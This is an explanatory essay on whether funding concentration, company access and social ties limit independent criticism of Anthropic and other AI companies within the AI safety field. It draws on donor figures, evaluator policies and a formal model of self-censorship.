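# Funding dependence and social ties as limits on independent criticism within AI safety

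## What is the worry, and what counts as independent criticism?

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause very large-scale harm, up to human extinction, and how to prevent it. The field is small, and a few donors pay for much of its research. Its members also have close ties to the companies they study. Some used to work at one, some share an office with current employees, and some need a company's permission to examine its models. The worry is that people in this position scrutinize the companies' plans less rigorously than they otherwise would.

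Suppose a researcher at a small institute doubts the strategy of a leading AI company. Some of the company's staff donate to the institute, which would have to lay people off without their money. Two of her friends work at the company, and she may apply there one day. Nobody has told her to keep quiet. She can publish her doubts as they stand, soften them, or write about something else, and a reader who sees only the finished article can't tell which she did. Some real institutes are in roughly this position. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of employees of the AI company Anthropic, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. All of that money came as unrestricted gifts, however, and the policy forbids funding that gives a donor editorial control.

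Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is at the centre of most of the dispute. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021, and Fortune (2026) noted that it has long presented itself as more safety-minded than the other leading developers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Much of the field's early money and staff came from effective altruism, a philanthropic and social movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who are also investors in Anthropic.

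### Testing a strategy

Testing a strategy means finding the assumptions it rests on and asking which of them would make it fail if they were false. Anthropic's strategy is a good example. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company in September 2026, described its staff as "locked in a race to get there first". Fortune (2026) reported when he left that they were acting on the theory that no rival would be as responsible, so Anthropic had the best chance of working out how to build extremely powerful AI safely.

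That theory assumes that other companies will build such systems anyway, at about the same time. It also assumes that Anthropic will stay more careful than its rivals even when this costs it money, that its presence among the leading developers adds more safety than speed, and that it will notice and stop if the technology becomes too dangerous to continue. A critic can dispute any one of these assumptions without disputing the others. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, challenged Anthropic's carefulness in November 2026. The Center charged that the company had weakened its safety policy that February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. A different critic might grant that Anthropic is careful but argue that it speeds up everyone else, in which case the plan would fail however good the company's safety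 research was.

Independent criticism matters more in AI safety than in most technical fields because the outcomes people fear have not happened. Cracks in a bridge can show an engineer that the design was wrong. METR warns that with advanced AI, events could move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger is obvious. Evaluators can already measure many things, such as which tasks an AI agent can complete unaided. But no measurement yet settles whether a company's whole plan will work, so people often rely on expert judgement, without an observed failure to correct it if it is biased.

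Independent criticism is the testing of an organisation's strategy or claims by people who lose nothing important if the organisation dislikes their conclusions. Independence depends on what critics stand to lose, not on their attitude, so a person who admires Anthropic can be an independent critic of it. A person who loathes Anthropic may still lack independence if they rely on a rival company or a political patron. Independent critics can also be wrong, and they may know too little, especially when the best evidence is held inside the company.

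Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independent evaluators as those that hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. In the same announcement, Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access to the company, on the grounds that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Such access lets an evaluator see far more than an outsider does, but it lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, so on a strict reading of "operationally" the evaluator already depends on the company.

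### Money, employment, access and friendship

Money is the easiest tie to see. Funding dependence means relying on one donor, or on donors who decide alike, for so much of a budget that losing them would threaten the work. Ten grants from foundations that all take the same advice count as one grant for this purpose. Funding can also come as goods. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable models), but it uses a significant amount of free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. The blogger SE Gyges objects that tokens are worth cash and, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), puts the value of METR's in the millions of dollars. METR's rule on employees' donations used to be looser. Its head, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, once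 described a policy under which staff of AI companies could donate if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding.

Employment includes past jobs, current contracts and jobs a person hopes to get. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members assess AI companies' models, published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. Hoped-for jobs are even harder for a rule to catch, because no record of them exists until someone makes an offer.

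Access dependence means relying on a company's permission to see the models, documents or staff that one's work requires. It differs from funding dependence because an evaluator that loses a donor can look for another, but only Anthropic can let anyone examine Anthropic's unreleased models.

Social ties include friendship, marriage, family, shared houses and shared offices. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works out of a research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges, who quotes the disclosure and praises its candour, compares it with the rules for financial auditors, under which an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest. Grantmakers have similar ties. In the public summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, Open Philanthropy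 acknowledged that many of its staff had close personal ties to organisations that benefited from its grants. It added that such ties give staff useful context, which is surely true, since a grantmaker who knew nobody in a field this small would struggle to judge its work.

Any of these ties can create a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or personal stake that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does.

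### How a tie could change what people say

The crudest way to limit criticism is open pressure, as when a donor threatens to withhold a grant or a company hints that it won't invite an evaluator back. This kind of pressure is hard to keep secret, because at least two people know about it and one of them may talk.

Self-censorship means withholding or softening a view because one expects stating it to have bad consequences. The researcher with friends at the company could do this without anyone having asked her to. She may also misjudge the consequences, and soften her article because she believes a donor would punish her when the donor would have welcomed the argument.

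A selection effect changes a field's average opinion through who gets funded or hired, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 young researchers apply for grants, and half think a company's strategy is sound while half don't. A donor who finds the supporters somewhat more persuasive funds 30 of them and 15 of the doubters. Two thirds of the funded researchers then back the strategy, even though all of them state their views honestly. Hiring has the same effect, since people who think a company is reckless seldom apply to work there. Friendship does too, when researchers fill a post by asking people they already know.

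Selection is the hardest of these routes to assess by asking people about themselves. A researcher can truthfully say that no donor has ever influenced her, but donors' choices may still explain why she is the one being asked, rather than a colleague with other views.

Critics often conflate the claim that a tie exists with the claim that it changed what somebody said, though the two need different evidence. Bak-Coleman's article opens with an invented case that illustrates the difference well. A man called Andy leaves the AI company he founded with his sister and sets up an evaluation group. Their father, whom the pair had pitched on investing in the company, funds the group through his charity. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He worries that he would lose the job and any future evaluations if he wrote a harsh report, so he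 writes a kind one. The story contains every tie on the list, and it works as a demonstration of what a set of rules might let through. But Bak-Coleman can state why Andy wrote a kind report, whereas in a real case the reason is in dispute and a list of ties can't establish it.

Better evidence would be a draft that became milder after a donor's phone call, or a consistent difference between the verdicts of people with and without ties who had read the same documents. A change in someone's public position soon after a tie began or ended would also be some evidence. Such evidence is scarce, but its scarcity doesn't show that anyone is free of influence, because self-censorship is hidden by nature. METR's head, writing as elizabethbarnes, acknowledged that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", but this was not an admission that any finding had changed.

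Capture is a much stronger accusation than conflict of interest. It means that a body meant to check an organisation has come to serve that organisation's interests. Bak-Coleman applies the word to evaluations that AEF-1 would allow. Gyges finds it a strange word for METR, arguing that METR was never a regulator and never independent, so there was nothing to capture. Anyone who alleges capture should explain what the body did for the company, not only whom its staff know.

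### Soft on Anthropic, or alarmist on its behalf?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access to its work. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Within days, critics were attacking METR and its donors from two directions.

One charge is that these ties make safety groups too lenient. Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because of its friendships, its free tokens, its small staff (about 35 people) and Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement at any time. By contrast, a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, who works for the government.

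The opposite charge is that the ties make the groups alarmist, and that the alarm serves Anthropic. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, a Washington Examiner investigation published on September 17, Crozier (2026) argues that the company's allies back the organisations that warn about AI. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described a loop in which evaluators produce alarming incidents, donors subsidise journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators more power. The charge also reached the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a political adviser to President Trump wrote a memo in which he claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and called the personal links around Amodei "The Anthropic knot". Anthropic's leaders say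 they do not belong to the effective altruism movement.

A thread on the social network X by Bass (2026) makes both charges. Bass points to Good Ventures' Anthropic stock, which by his count grew from $500 million to over $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and concludes that neither METR nor the groups that warn of AI doom can afford to see Anthropic fail. He also says that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. METR takes no money from AI companies, so this can only be a figure of speech for a longer chain from the stock to the foundation to the groups it supports. His argument also requires that METR's warnings about the dangers of AI be good for Anthropic, since otherwise they would conflict with his claim that METR will not hurt the company. He gives two reasons why the warnings might help Anthropic. They advertise how powerful the models are, and they may lead to rules that favour the company.

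The two charges lead to different predictions. If ties make groups soft on Anthropic, groups close to the company would criticise it less often, or on smaller matters, than equally expert groups without ties. They would also treat OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic on similar facts, and they would criticise Anthropic more sharply once a tie ended. If ties make groups alarmist, those same groups would rate the danger from AI higher than experts without ties do, warn about it more loudly as Anthropic's value rises, and favour regulation that burdens Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic.

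Some evidence on alarmism comes from *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), which cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Alexander also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the fear to sell products, and the survey predates the rise in Good Ventures' holding that Bass describes. It is weaker evidence against a more modest charge of selection, in which the fear is sincere but donors decide which of the frightened people get a salary and an audience.

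The bluntest form of the softness charge also faces counterexamples, because some harsh criticism of Anthropic does come from inside the field. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on effective altruism's own forum, calls the company's governance weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 2026, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The question that matters is whether such criticism comes from people who depend on Anthropic's friends and donors, or mostly from those with little to lose.

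The alarmist side has relied heavily on charts of who funds whom. A report by the Bull Moose Project placed Coefficient Giving at the centre of a donor network that had given more than $611 million to political candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's coverage of the report deceptive. Even if every figure is right, a total that combines politicians with research groups doesn't show how much money reached anyone who evaluates models. Gyges and Bass both trace money from Anthropic's investors to METR, and one infers that METR will go easy on Anthropic while the other infers that it will also spread panic. The more basic problem is that the chart would look the same if both were wrong and donors who already feared AI had simply given money to researchers who shared that fear.

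Together, the charges can also account for anything a safety group does. Critics can attribute its silence about Anthropic to its donors' influence, and dismiss its warnings about AI as marketing for the company. A fair test has to use statements that would hurt Anthropic under either theory, such as that it should stop training larger models or that investors should not believe its safety claims, and compare how often experts with and without ties are willing to make them.

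## Who pays for AI safety work, and how close are payers, researchers and companies?

Comparing experts with and without ties requires knowing who has them, and the obvious place to start is the largest payer, Coefficient Giving. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

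Good Ventures, which supplies most of this money, has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers find and investigate grants, and Moskovitz and Tuna can decline to fund them. In 2024 they withdrew from several areas at once. *An update from Good Ventures* put these areas at less than 5% of the foundation's annual grantmaking, but a group working in one of them could have lost most of its budget.

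There are also few grantmakers. Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety grants, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct over $100 million.

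### How large is Coefficient Giving's share?

The answer depends on what one counts as the whole. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, covers eleven funders. Its figures are rough, often best guesses from public information, and the five funders with the largest expected budgets for 2026 are these:

| Funder | Whose money | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
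| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |

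Coefficient Giving supplied a little over 70% of the eleven funders' combined total in 2025 and should supply about 56% in 2026. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, $400 million, is higher than the funder's own figure of $351 million, probably because the bulletin's compiler added up every public grant from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, while the official figure covers narrower categories. The combined total also counts some money twice, such as Coefficient Giving's payments to another funder on the list.

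Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a much lower share. It estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work in 2023 ($9–15 billion) as to AI safety and security in 2024. This implies a 2024 total of $450–750 million for AI safety and security, of which Coefficient Giving's $168 million is 22–37%. The true share may be higher, since the $168 million may leave out some of Coefficient Giving's grants for AI policy.

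*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts Coefficient Giving's share at 30 to 40% of all tracked funding. That estimate rests on about $336 million of grants since 2017, which is less than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 alone, so the percentage can only describe an earlier period. Elsewhere the article gives the same $336 million as the organisation's total for all causes since 2011. The actual total is more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

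The bulletin also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. If they spent $1 billion on them in 2026, a figure chosen only for illustration, Coefficient Giving's share of the total would fall from 56% to 36%. But we would learn little about independent criticism from that lower share, because an institute that wants to publish an attack on Anthropic's strategy can't turn to Anthropic's safety budget for funding instead. The relevant amount is the money the institute could get elsewhere if Coefficient Giving refused, and company budgets mostly don't count towards it.

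Some other donors' money should probably be counted with Coefficient Giving's. In October 2025 its staff were advising over 20 individual donors on AI safety, and the recruitment post of May 2026 mentions dozens of AI safety funders, some with billions to give. If these donors usually follow the advice, a group that fails to convince Coefficient Giving loses their money too, but they are a real alternative if they treat the advice as one opinion among several. Nobody has published how often they disagree with their adviser, so the 56% is best read as a lower bound on the share of the listed money that passes through one set of grantmakers.

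### The call for more funders

Coefficient Giving acknowledged the problem in the October 2025 post, published when it was still Open Philanthropy. Its staff wrote that the organisation and Good Ventures held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and that other donors could correct their blind spots. For example, they said they had been slow to see that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and were glad that a smaller multi-donor fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for such work in the meantime.

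In the post, Coefficient Giving's staff also said they could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own next grant. One reason is that Good Ventures turns down some projects the staff think are excellent, and they named conservative groups working on AI policy as a possible example. Another is that many of the best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. Such a grantee can accept a dollar from Good Ventures only after finding roughly a dollar elsewhere, so a new donor's dollar can bring in a second one.

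This is good evidence that Coefficient Giving doesn't want a monopoly, but its grantees have still found it hard to diversify their funding. In the comments under the recruitment post, a Coefficient Giving employee listed reasons why good organisations remain short of money. One was that they are looking for other funders while "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money".

### The other payers

Sam Bankman-Fried was another large donor to the field until November 2022, when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in a fraud. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that AI safety lost roughly $32 million a year in grants. Charities didn't receive promised money they had planned around, and some had to return grants they had already received. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and Fortune (2025) reported that the stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

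The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, made 89 grants in 2025. Unlike Coefficient Giving, it hires people from the community for a month or two to investigate applicants and allocate a few million dollars, so the same permanent staff don't always make the decisions. But its budget has stayed flat at $20–40 million a year while Coefficient Giving's has multiplied. In 2026 the programmer and organiser Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses the same process and is expected to give $20 million in its first year. Its starting money comes from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others, so it adds new decision-makers to the field but few new donors.

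The growth of Longview Philanthropy, which advises major philanthropists independently of Coefficient Giving, looks like a bigger change. The bulletin's compiler estimates an almost sixfold rise in Longview's AI safety giving in a year, but the estimate is uncertain because it comes from doubling the growth in Longview's published total over the first half of 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation would supply about a third of the money that the bulletin expects from funders other than Coefficient Giving in 2026. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the team that makes these grants. A group that studies OpenAI could therefore reduce its dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna but become dependent on OpenAI's share price.

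Government money ought to be the alternative to both, but the largest private donor, Open Philanthropy, helped fund one of the main American programmes, a $10.9 million partnership with the National Science Foundation. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said that several governments now have AI safety institutes but struggle to keep their staff. He thought research groups like those his organisation funds clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. He has an interest in saying so, but the funding figures support his claim.

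### What dependence looks like from inside one group

Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the progress of AI, and governments and newspapers rely on its data. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $50 million in donations between June 2022 and October 2026. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of this, or 96%. Tallinn gave the next largest amount, $1.2 million, in his own name and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The total leaves out gifts under $70,000 and one grant without a stated amount, but neither could change these shares much.

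Epoch also earns fees from clients including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, the EU's AI Office and a British government department. When it chooses partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial control over what it publishes. It also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks because it expects its work to matter most when those stocks do well. Epoch doesn't recommend policies or grade companies' strategies, so it has fewer occasions than an evaluator to offend anyone, but critics of those strategies often use its numbers. In 2026 Coefficient Giving renewed its support with $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given in the previous four. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity with this money, so it will have more to lose if Coefficient Giving stops funding it.

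Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that might be trying to escape oversight. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million, according to tax filings cited in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The drop could mean that a donor withdrew support. The article treats it as a sign of fragility but acknowledges that a grant cycle may simply have ended.

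Accounting could also produce this drop without any change in donors' support. An American charity generally records an unconditional multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it, then shows little or nothing while it spends the money. The filing names no donors, so we can't tell from it whether this happened at Redwood. A falling-out is unlikely, because Coefficient Giving gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, as Smith reported, and in 2026 its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years. The $22,060 is therefore poor evidence that Redwood was punished or abandoned. The large grants are better evidence of dependence, because a group whose budget comes from a few very large grants could lose much of it through a single decision.

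Coefficient Giving declined a $1 million request from the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety start-up. In a May 2026 post-mortem quoted in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he described the market as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Decisions took six months, with no contact in between, while he lived on his savings. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies released features similar to his safety tools. He concluded that the field's selection pressures produce too little of the work he thinks it most needs.

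A founder who was turned down is not a neutral judge of the funder, and $1 million is a lot to ask for a product that AI companies were about to offer themselves. Nothing in his account suggests that his opinions of any company affected the refusal. Still, his case shows the risk that concentrated funding creates for applicants. When one funder supplies more than half the money, its mistake can close a good project, whereas in a field with ten funders of similar size the same mistake would only delay the project, because the next funder may see what the first one missed.

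Coefficient Giving has also begun to decide which new groups get started. The recruitment post describes a shift towards finding gaps in the field, recruiting a founder for each and helping the new group start quickly. The gaps it lists include a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised third-party auditors. If this goes to plan, Coefficient Giving will have chosen the founders of some of the organisations that judge Anthropic. It has also become faster. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, and $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Speed is a benefit if powerful AI is a few years away, as many of its staff believe, but it also leaves less time for anyone to object to a choice.

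### Anthropic's shares and the field's future budget

The field's largest donors got involved with Anthropic early. Moskovitz was among its first investors and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. A New York Times article of November 19, 2026, reproduced in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), quotes a spokesman who said that the couple moved the whole stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. He declined to name the nonprofit, and the article gives the shares' value only as billions of dollars. Critics such as Bass have treated the stake as Good Ventures' property and put a value on it, but the couple's own statements do not confirm either claim.

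Good Ventures may or may not be that nonprofit. Its latest filing in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows assets of $7.94 billion, but it covers 2024, before the transfer. The couple invested early and gave away a stake that is now very valuable, but it is not established that the foundation which pays for most AI safety research owns it. If the shares will one day pay for safety grants, a fall in Anthropic's value would shrink the budgets of the groups that evaluate it, so those groups would have a reason to hope it does well. They would not have that reason if the shares will pay for something else.

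Moskovitz himself told the Times that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, and that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". A grantee that publishes the same opinion is agreeing with its largest donor. Arguing that helping to found Anthropic was a mistake would take more nerve, because it also criticizes the donor.

Much larger sums may be coming, because Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledge at about $37.8 billion, assuming that each co-founder held roughly 1.8% of a company then valued at $380 billion. (Transformer is a news site whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving.) Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19 and reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard reported that the pledge was worth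 $112 billion at the offering price. If the co-founders gave just 1% of that to AI safety in one year, they would match what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on it in 2026.

Anthropic itself intends to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It also matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. The listing raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), but that money goes to Anthropic's business, not to charity.

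Charities have so far received much less than the headlines suggest. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The only co-founder's gift that Pollard described as imminent was to Trump Accounts, a children's savings programme. Some employees sold shares earlier, in an offer worth up to $6 billion in February 2026, and Transluce was already receiving gifts from Anthropic staff in 2025. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had shown prospective investors a large non-cash charity expense, which suggests that a lot of stock is already committed. Such pledges aren't legally binding, and few of the rich donors who made them in the past have given the money away quickly.

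Nobody knows how much Anthropic's employees will donate to AI safety, and some of their donations may go to other causes, such as malaria nets. Likely recipients include nonprofits that might review AI companies' safety claims. Anthropic's safety policy, as revised in February 2026, recommends that leading AI companies have outside bodies do such reviews and requires that reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote at the time that the company's employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could be a major source of donations for these nonprofits. METR told Transformer in March that it took no money from AI companies' executives or from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that it was generally stricter in practice. At the time, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence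 Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' staff.

The donors may also keep control of the company. Dina (2026), in *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’*, relayed a report that Anthropic wanted its co-founders to hold 50.1% of the votes after the listing, although each owned only about 2% of the shares. The same seven people could then control the company and fund much of the research into whether it is run safely. They might give generously to their critics, but critics could not count on that money when planning their budgets.

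Coefficient Giving would probably handle some of this money. Smith called it a favourite of Anthropic's executives and said that it and the OpenAI Foundation were expected to be the two main vehicles for the new philanthropy. Berger replied that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and has said elsewhere that he doesn't expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role. Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding could fall sharply in the next few years. Whether that made the field more independent would depend on who replaced it, and at present the most likely replacements are people who got rich from the companies being evaluated.

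### Shared careers, marriages and boards

The social ties within AI safety are older than its funding. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) traces how the community around effective altruism and existential risk grew into a research field. It examines online forums, career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions, and argues that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforced each other. A newcomer could meet the ideas on a forum, get career advice from people who held them, and then enter a contest set up by the same circle. The paper is a qualitative account of an earlier and much smaller field, so it can describe how agreement spread but can't measure how much disagreement would otherwise have survived.

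Fieldbuilding grants now do much of this work on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving has supported MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses in AI safety. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. Coefficient Giving also launched Project Tailwind in 2026 to find founders for new safety organisations, and staff at frontier AI companies are among the people it most hopes to attract. The OpenAI Foundation has hired one of Coefficient Giving's programme leaders to run its work on AI and disease. Because the field is so small, evaluators and the people they evaluate have often had the same teachers and sometimes the same employer.

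Karnofsky's career connects the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, with two AI companies. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and then Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic's technical staff, where he helps write its safety policy. Open Philanthropy's grantees discuss Anthropic more often than any other company.

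*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but it went too far in claiming that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grantmakers to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who might overlap with their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team can then tell the other approvers about a conflict, bring in an independent reviewer or remove the grantmaker from the decision. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

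A more likely weakness of the policy is that its rules mainly address ties between a grantmaker and the group that receives the money. Suppose a grantmaker has a close friend at Anthropic and has to decide on a grant to an institute that wants to show that Anthropic's strategy is reckless. The friend has no connection with the institute, so a list of ties to grantees might not reveal the problem. A careful grantmaker would still report the friendship under the catch-all for any other interest that may cause a conflict. But the published summary doesn't mention this kind of case, even though it matters most for independent criticism.

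Some of the same people are also involved in charities unrelated to AI. As of February 2025, according to GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures*, Daniela Amodei and an Open Philanthropy programme officer both sat on GiveWell's board. The heads of two global health organisations that work with GiveWell belonged to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors, and Amodei withdrew from any decision about those organisations. These arrangements are public and properly handled, but the field is small enough that people who disagree about Anthropic's strategy may still have to work together on global health.

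Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and he also pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His stated priorities include speed limits for AI development, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, all of which would constrain Anthropic along with other developers. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. An Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on the method. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first, but it has also cut the company's score repeatedly, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which describes the arrangement, concedes that the ratings look rigorous. The ranking could suggest favouritism, though the cuts count against that. A second team with no funding from shareholders in the companies could settle more of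 this by scoring them on the same published criteria.

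## How could dependence weaken criticism without anyone giving an order?

A donor can reduce criticism of a company without asking grantees to hold back, or even wanting them to. Grantees may stay quiet because they guess that criticizing the company would cost them funding. Even if they say what they think, the donor's funding choices may slowly change which of them can keep working.

### The price of publishing

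Suppose a safety group with a $2 million budget is deciding whether to publish a critique of a leading AI company's strategy. Its director guesses that publishing would add 5 percentage points to the chance that an offended donor leaves. If one donor gives $1.6 million, the expected loss is 5% of that, or $80,000. If four donors give $400,000 each and only one would take offence, the expected loss is $20,000. But if all four follow the same adviser, and the adviser takes offence, they would leave together, and the expected loss is $80,000 again. The group's protection depends on the number of separate decisions behind its income, which can be much smaller than the number of donors.

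The expected loss also understates how frightening it is to depend on a single donor. Suppose all four donors would take offence, but each decides independently whether to stop funding the group, with the same 5-point risk. The expected loss is still $80,000, and the group is more likely to lose at least one donor. But the chance of losing all four is about 1 in 160,000, compared with 1 in 20 when they act as one. The group could probably survive losing $400,000, but losing $1.6 million would close it.

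The group bears this loss alone but shares the benefit with everyone else. Suppose the critique would help 50 groups, including its author, make better plans, and that this would be worth $500,000 to the field and $10,000 to the author. If the author considered only its own interests, it would stay silent even when its expected loss was $20,000, and the field would be $480,000 worse off. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) bases a theory of revolutions on similar reasoning. One citizen has almost no influence on who governs, so people in the model ignore the benefits of a better government. They weigh only their personal rewards and punishments against the discomfort of pretending to hold views they don't.

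Most people in AI safety are less selfish than this. A director who gave the field's gain a fifth of the weight she gave her own would publish despite an $80,000 cost. But altruism can also be a reason to stay silent. If she believes that her group's research may help to prevent a catastrophe, she will count a lost grant as harm to the world, and may decide in good conscience that one article isn't worth that harm. Her reasoning is hard to fault in a single case, but if all 50 directors follow it, nobody publishes the critique.

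Fear also affects some critics more than others. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models people who want to criticize an authority, such as a government or a corporation, that may punish them for it. Each person wants to express a level of criticism *d*, between 0 and 1, and chooses the level *a* that they actually express. Their payoff is *b* × (1 − *d* + *a*) minus any punishment, where *b* is their boldness. Before any punishment is subtracted, softening a view therefore always lowers the payoff, and lowers it more for bolder people. The authority ignores criticism up to a tolerated level, *t*.

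Losing a grant is an all-or-nothing punishment, and a donor is very unlikely to miss a published article, so a critic's best choice is either to say everything or to retreat to the level of criticism the donor tolerates. A critic says everything only if *b* × (*d* − *t*) is greater than the punishment, where *b* is the critic's boldness, *d* is how severely they want to criticize, and *t* is the tolerated level. With a boldness of 1, a tolerated level of 0.2 and a punishment of 0.5, someone who wants to criticize at 0.6 retreats to 0.2, while someone at 0.8 publishes in full. The public therefore hears mild criticism and furious criticism but nothing in between. So ferocious attacks on Anthropic by a few well-known people don't show that more moderate critics feel free to speak.

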